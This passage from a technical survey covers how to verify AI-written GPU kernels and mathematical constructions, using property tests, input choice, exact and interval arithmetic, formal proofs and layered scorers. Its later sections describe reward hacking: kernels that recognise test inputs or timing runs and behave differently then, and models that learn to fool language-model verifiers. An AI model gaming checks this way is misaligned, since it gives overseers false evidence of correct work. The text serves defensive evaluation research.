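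The nineteen kernels work well as a regression test for whether a change has broken the verifier. They give little evidence of how many unknown faults it misses, because the same people chose the tricks and wrote the gates. *Measuring the Checker* makes this objection to small sets of hand-planted bugs in general.

### Properties that always hold

Many operations have properties that hold for every ordinary input. Softmax rows sum to 1, and adding the same number to every entry in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. Doubling one input of a matrix product doubles the output. A scorer can test these properties by running only the candidate, so it can also catch a mistake that the candidate shares with the reference.

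These checks usually need a small tolerance. Rounding to bf16 can change each softmax output by up to 0.39%, so a correct kernel's row sum can be off by about as much, and a tolerance of 0.01 is reasonable. The chunked softmax kernel described earlier produces a row sum that is off by 383. The shift test can use a smaller tolerance, because adding 100 to every input changes a correct fp32 kernel's outputs by only about 0.001%, due to rounding of the shifted inputs.

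Doubling one input matrix of a matrix-product kernel gives a check that needs no tolerance. Multiplying a floating-point number by 2 changes only its exponent, so a kernel that adds in a fixed order makes the same rounding errors at twice the size. Its output should double exactly unless a number overflows or becomes subnormal. Multiplying by 3 can introduce new rounding errors, so that check needs a tolerance.

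Wrong kernels can satisfy these properties too. A kernel that returns all zeros passes the doubling test, and a softmax kernel that returns 1/d for every entry in a row of d passes both softmax tests without reading its input. Property checks therefore supplement a reference but don't replace it. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* notes that researchers have derived such relations for a few operations, but that testers of model-written kernels have not adopted the practice.

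### Which inputs expose a bug

Every check depends on an input that triggers the fault. Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (June 2026) compared seven ways of generating inputs on 26 small programs, 16 correct and 10 with planted bugs. Each program ran eight times under each method. The table shows four of the methods.

| Inputs | Buggy runs detected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
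| Boundary sizes only (1, 3 or 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Regular sizes only (128, 256 or 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes with extreme and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |

The effect of size was clearest for two softmax kernels with spare-position bugs like the one described earlier. The detection rate for both was zero with only regular sizes, but with boundary sizes it rose to 100% for one and 62% for the other. The zero rate does not apply to every bug that depends on shape.

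Boundary sizes alone aren't enough either. They exposed a faulty attention kernel in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed sizes. If that kernel is the one that omits the division by the square root of the vector length, this is probably because the division hardly matters for short vectors. With eight runs per bug, these percentages are rough, but they support using both kinds of size. The task description should also include the requirement that the kernel work on other shapes, since a kernel written for one stated shape is otherwise a fair answer.

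*Measuring the Checker* chose inputs by recording which planted faults each one exposed. The best two inputs per task detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's official five. When the researchers used only half of the faults to choose the inputs, two inputs still detected 94.8% of the other half. The best sets usually combined one ordinary random input with one or two designed to expose a particular weakness. Ordinary inputs remain necessary because a kernel that reads from the wrong place in an array of mostly zeros usually reads another zero, which hides the fault.

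### Exact arithmetic for constructions

A scorer can check a mathematical construction, such as a circle packing, more strictly than it can check a kernel. Every finite floating-point number exactly equals a fraction, so the scorer can convert the candidate's output to fractions and do the rest in rational arithmetic, without rounding.

For example, suppose one circle has its centre at (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.45, and another has its centre at (0.8, 0.9) and radius 0.0504. They don't overlap if

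(difference in x)² + (difference in y)² ≥ (sum of radii)².

The left side is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. With three significant digits, the sum of the radii, 0.5004, rounds to 0.500, and its square is 0.250. The test therefore wrongly accepts the circles as touching, even though its tolerance is zero.

In rational arithmetic, the sum of the radii is 1251/2500, and its square is 1,565,001/6,250,000. The squared distance between the centers is 1,562,500/6,250,000, which is smaller, so the circles overlap and the test rejects them.

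Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With three digits, the sum of the radii lies between 0.500 and 0.501, and its square between 0.250 and 0.252. The left side is exactly 0.250. For the scorer to prove that the circles don't overlap, the lowest possible left side must be at least the highest possible right side. Since 0.250 is less than 0.252, the scorer rejects the packing. If the second radius were 0.0499, the upper limits for the sum and its square would be 0.500 and 0.250, and the test would pass.

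Interval arithmetic can reject a valid pair of circles that nearly touch, but it never accepts an overlap. In fp64 the interval bounds are so close together that shrinking each circle by a trillionth of the square's side avoids most false rejects.

Rational arithmetic suits short calculations, such as checking a packing of 26 circles, which has only 325 pairs that each need a few multiplications. In a long calculation, the fractions can grow to thousands of digits, and logarithms and square roots usually aren't fractions. Interval arithmetic can handle those functions and keeps the number of digits fixed.

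Interval calculations can also cover a whole range of inputs at once. In the earlier example, the function 0.01 − sin²(10πx) was positive at every sampled point but negative between them. An interval calculation over all x from 0 to 0.1 gives a lower limit of about −0.99, so the scorer can't certify that the function is positive.

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, combined a zero-tolerance check with a repair. A prompted model, Claude Fable 5.1, repeatedly rewrote a packing program. A verifier that shared no code with the program tested for overlaps, recomputed the sum of the radii and shrank the circles slightly. The shrinking matters because a zero-tolerance test in floating point can still miss a tiny overlap, as in the three-digit example.

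Keeping the checking code separate from the packing program prevents a bug in that program from also hiding the error it causes. The search improved ten published records by 2.4% to 5.4%, far more than rounding error could explain, and the site that keeps the records accepted the new results. The hand-written starting program had beaten all ten records before the model changed anything, so the results are better evidence that the verification works than that the search does.

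### A certified bound for matrix multiplication

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used exact checking on a much larger problem. The matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, so ω is at most 3. Earlier researchers had turned the search for better bounds into an optimisation problem in which any numbers that satisfy the constraints prove an upper bound on ω.

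Dupont and colleagues solved a version with about 7 million parameters in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and AlphaEvolve improved their optimisation program. The result lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. A gain this small could have come from slightly violated constraints, so they checked the result separately.

They rounded the solution to fractions and recomputed every quantity exactly except the logarithms. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that makes the constraint harder to satisfy. For example, one constraint requires a total of at least 8·log₂7, which is about 22.458839. A checker can safely require 22.4589 instead, and it should round down any logarithm that counts towards the total.

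The constraints also contain maxima with no simple formula. The solution includes extra numbers that prove an upper limit for each maximum, and replacing the maximum with that limit can only make the constraint harder to satisfy. The final bound therefore depends only on the underlying theorem and the checking code, not on the optimiser's rounding errors.

Other researchers have since improved the bound. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) certified 2.37115924. OpenAI then proved that ω is at most 9/4, a much larger improvement. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reaches 9/4 with an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic.

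### When a kernel proof is feasible

A formal proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, so there is no test set to exploit. Whether it covers rounding depends on how the proof represents numbers.

*LARK* (2026) describes a system in which models write proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. The system verified nine of ten kernels sampled from widely used software for serving language models, and found a previously unknown race condition in the tenth. But the proofs assume exact arithmetic. A kernel that computes variance with the one-pass formula, or softmax without subtracting the row maximum, could therefore pass, because both methods are algebraically correct. The proofs can catch missing terms and wrong indices, but not rounding or overflow errors.

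*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* reasons about fp32 directly and covers 30 KernelBench problems that its translators from PyTorch and CUDA can handle. It treats functions such as the exponential as unknown but identical in both programs, so the proof applies to the actual programs only if the kernel and PyTorch compute those functions identically. Exact equality in floating point also requires both programs to add in the same order, which would rule out many legitimate fast kernels. A separate tool proves that threads don't interfere with one another.

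Safety is easier to prove than equivalence to the reference. The system in *ProofWright* (2025) proved the absence of race conditions and illegal memory accesses for 74% of generated kernels on KernelBench's single-operation tasks, adding about three minutes per kernel, but it proved equivalence only for some elementwise operations. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that handles matrix products, convolutions and attention, but it also leaves out floating-point rounding.

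The fastest kernels are often the hardest to prove correct. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, looked for a proof tool before running a large kernel search on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. None of the tools they considered modelled the asynchronous matrix instructions that fast Blackwell kernels rely on, and the best one covered about 16% of their problems. They instead used tests to check their kernels, whose final versions had a median length of about 7,000 lines.

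For now, a floating-point proof is realistic for short kernels with simple arithmetic and a fixed order of addition. A construction that a scorer can check exactly doesn't need a separate proof, because the check already proves it correct.

### A scorer in layers

Many candidates fail the first check, so running every check on every candidate would waste time. The scorer can run the fastest checks first and save the slower ones for candidates that would earn a high reward.

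| Stage | Checks | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Before running | Forbidden library calls, memory limits | Every candidate |
| First runs | Closeness to an fp64 reference, a whole-number input, a boundary shape, output memory filled with NaNs | Candidates that compile |
| Timing | Speed compared with the hardware's limit | Candidates that pass |
| Before a high reward | Repeated runs, NaN pattern, shared memory, shifted and mixed-sign inputs | Candidates that would score above their group's average |
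| Final review | Many random seeds, memory-safety tools, code reading, a proof if feasible | The highest rewards and a random sample of the rest |

The hardware limit is quick to compute. Lin and colleagues divide the number of operations by the GPU's peak arithmetic speed, divide the amount of data the kernel has to move by the GPU's memory speed, and take the longer of the two times. KernelBench's fp32 softmax reads 6.4 GB and writes another 6.4 GB. At their GPU's memory speed of 8 TB per second, moving that data takes at least 1.6 milliseconds, so a reported time of 0.5 milliseconds needs investigating.

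They treat such a result as a reason for an audit, not as proof of cheating, because the estimate may be wrong or the input may contain repeated values that allow a legitimate shortcut. The limit also does not detect wrong kernels that run at believable speeds.

Qu and colleagues used prompted agents running Claude Opus 5.5, with no training, to write kernels, and checked the kernels in stages. Every candidate had to pass the benchmark's own test on all its workloads. Plain code then retested each new best kernel on other shapes and extreme values. Before submitting a kernel to the public leaderboard, they repeated these tests with 16 random seeds and checked for memory errors, reduced precision and known reward hacks.

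When the agents ran the extra tests themselves, the tests took up an estimated quarter of the reserved GPU time. After the change, only 2.6% of candidates went through the extra tests, but those candidates included about 95% of the new best kernels. Of the new best kernels tested, 1.8% failed outright.

One kernel that failed the stricter check had a speedup of 5.73 and used fp16 arithmetic whose error grew with the length of the sum. Fixing it reduced the speedup to 4.17, but the search continued from the corrected kernel and eventually reached 15.20.

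A search only needs its final kernels to be correct. In training, however, an unchecked exploit does damage even if it isn't the fastest response, so the fourth stage in the table applies to every candidate above its group's average.

Random checks alone need a large penalty to discourage an exploit. Suppose an exploit earns 3, a correct kernel earns 1.5, and the scorer checks one candidate in five. If a caught exploit scores zero, exploits still earn 2.4 on average. Scoring caught exploits at −5 lowers that average to 1.4, just below the 1.5 for a correct kernel, but it also makes it much more harmful to reject a correct kernel by mistake.

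Shah and Shrestha used their verifier as a training reward. A kernel scored 0 if it didn't compile, 0.1 if it failed any gate, and between 0.5 and 4, depending on its speed, if it passed them all. A fast but wrong kernel therefore couldn't outscore a correct one, provided that it failed at least one gate.

They trained a model to edit kernels with this reward. Of 320 attempted edits, 208 didn't apply to the source code, 37 failed the gates and 52 passed without making the kernel faster. The model was too weak to find an exploit worth learning, so the experiment hardly tested the gates, though they may have worked well.

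### Language models as verifiers

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* uses language models to screen kernels before running them on a GPU. Its search generates eight kernels at a time, and three prompted models check each one for compilation, memory and numerical errors. Only the four kernels with the most votes are run. The paper's benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several input configurations and initial states, and covers gradients as well as forward computations.

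The researchers tuned each verifier's prompt on 30 kernels, half correct and half wrong. The compilation verifier judged 82% correctly, the memory verifier 80% and the numerical verifier 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a balanced set, 73% accuracy corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.46, well below the 0.91 estimated earlier for KernelBench's ordinary check on arithmetic faults.

This is accurate enough for a filter, because accepting a wrong kernel wastes one GPU test, and if the model rejects a good one, the search can generate another. The researchers report that filtering raised the share of proposals that passed the hardware tests by up to 30%.

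A language model used as a verifier isn't accurate enough to decide the reward. Shah and Shrestha object that each language model has its own rate of false accepts, which has to be measured separately, whereas their gates make fixed comparisons. A model under training could also learn to write code or comments that cause false accepts. Language models are more useful at the end of the process, checking the fastest kernels for shortcuts that no test covers, as long as a pass from the language model can't override a failed test.

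### Remaining weaknesses

If a reference is wrong, an exact check against it requires the same wrong answer. Rational arithmetic would not have corrected the faulty formula in AlphaEvolve's scorer, for example. Even a careful verifier's reference can need repair. When a gate exposed a missing input check in one of Shah and Shrestha's kernels, they had to add the check to the reference as well. A second reference by a different author, or a property that follows directly from the task's definition, can expose some of these errors.

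The code around the checks can fail too. For a while, Qu and colleagues' scorer counted a kernel as correct even if it had run on fewer workloads than required.

A model can also learn a fixed set of tests. Four of the five fastest entries in the QR competition recognised particular types of test matrix. A kernel could similarly detect whole-number inputs or NaNs, run slow and careful code on them, and use a faster, less reliable method while the scorer is timing it. Shah and Shrestha fix their random seeds so that others can reproduce each verdict. This is appropriate for an audit, but risky in training. A training scorer should draw new shapes and values each time and measure speed on some of the inputs it uses for checking. It should also keep a few kinds of test out of the reward and use them to track exploits, as described earlier.

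Compute limits how much of this checking is practical. Running more test inputs takes fairly little compute once a kernel has compiled, and *Measuring the Checker* cut compilation from about 200 seconds to 84 milliseconds by using NVIDIA's runtime compiler. Proofs take much longer. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, each round of writing and checking a kernel took five to six minutes on one workstation. At that rate, the roughly 14,000 kernels in a training run like Liu and colleagues' would take more than 1,200 hours.
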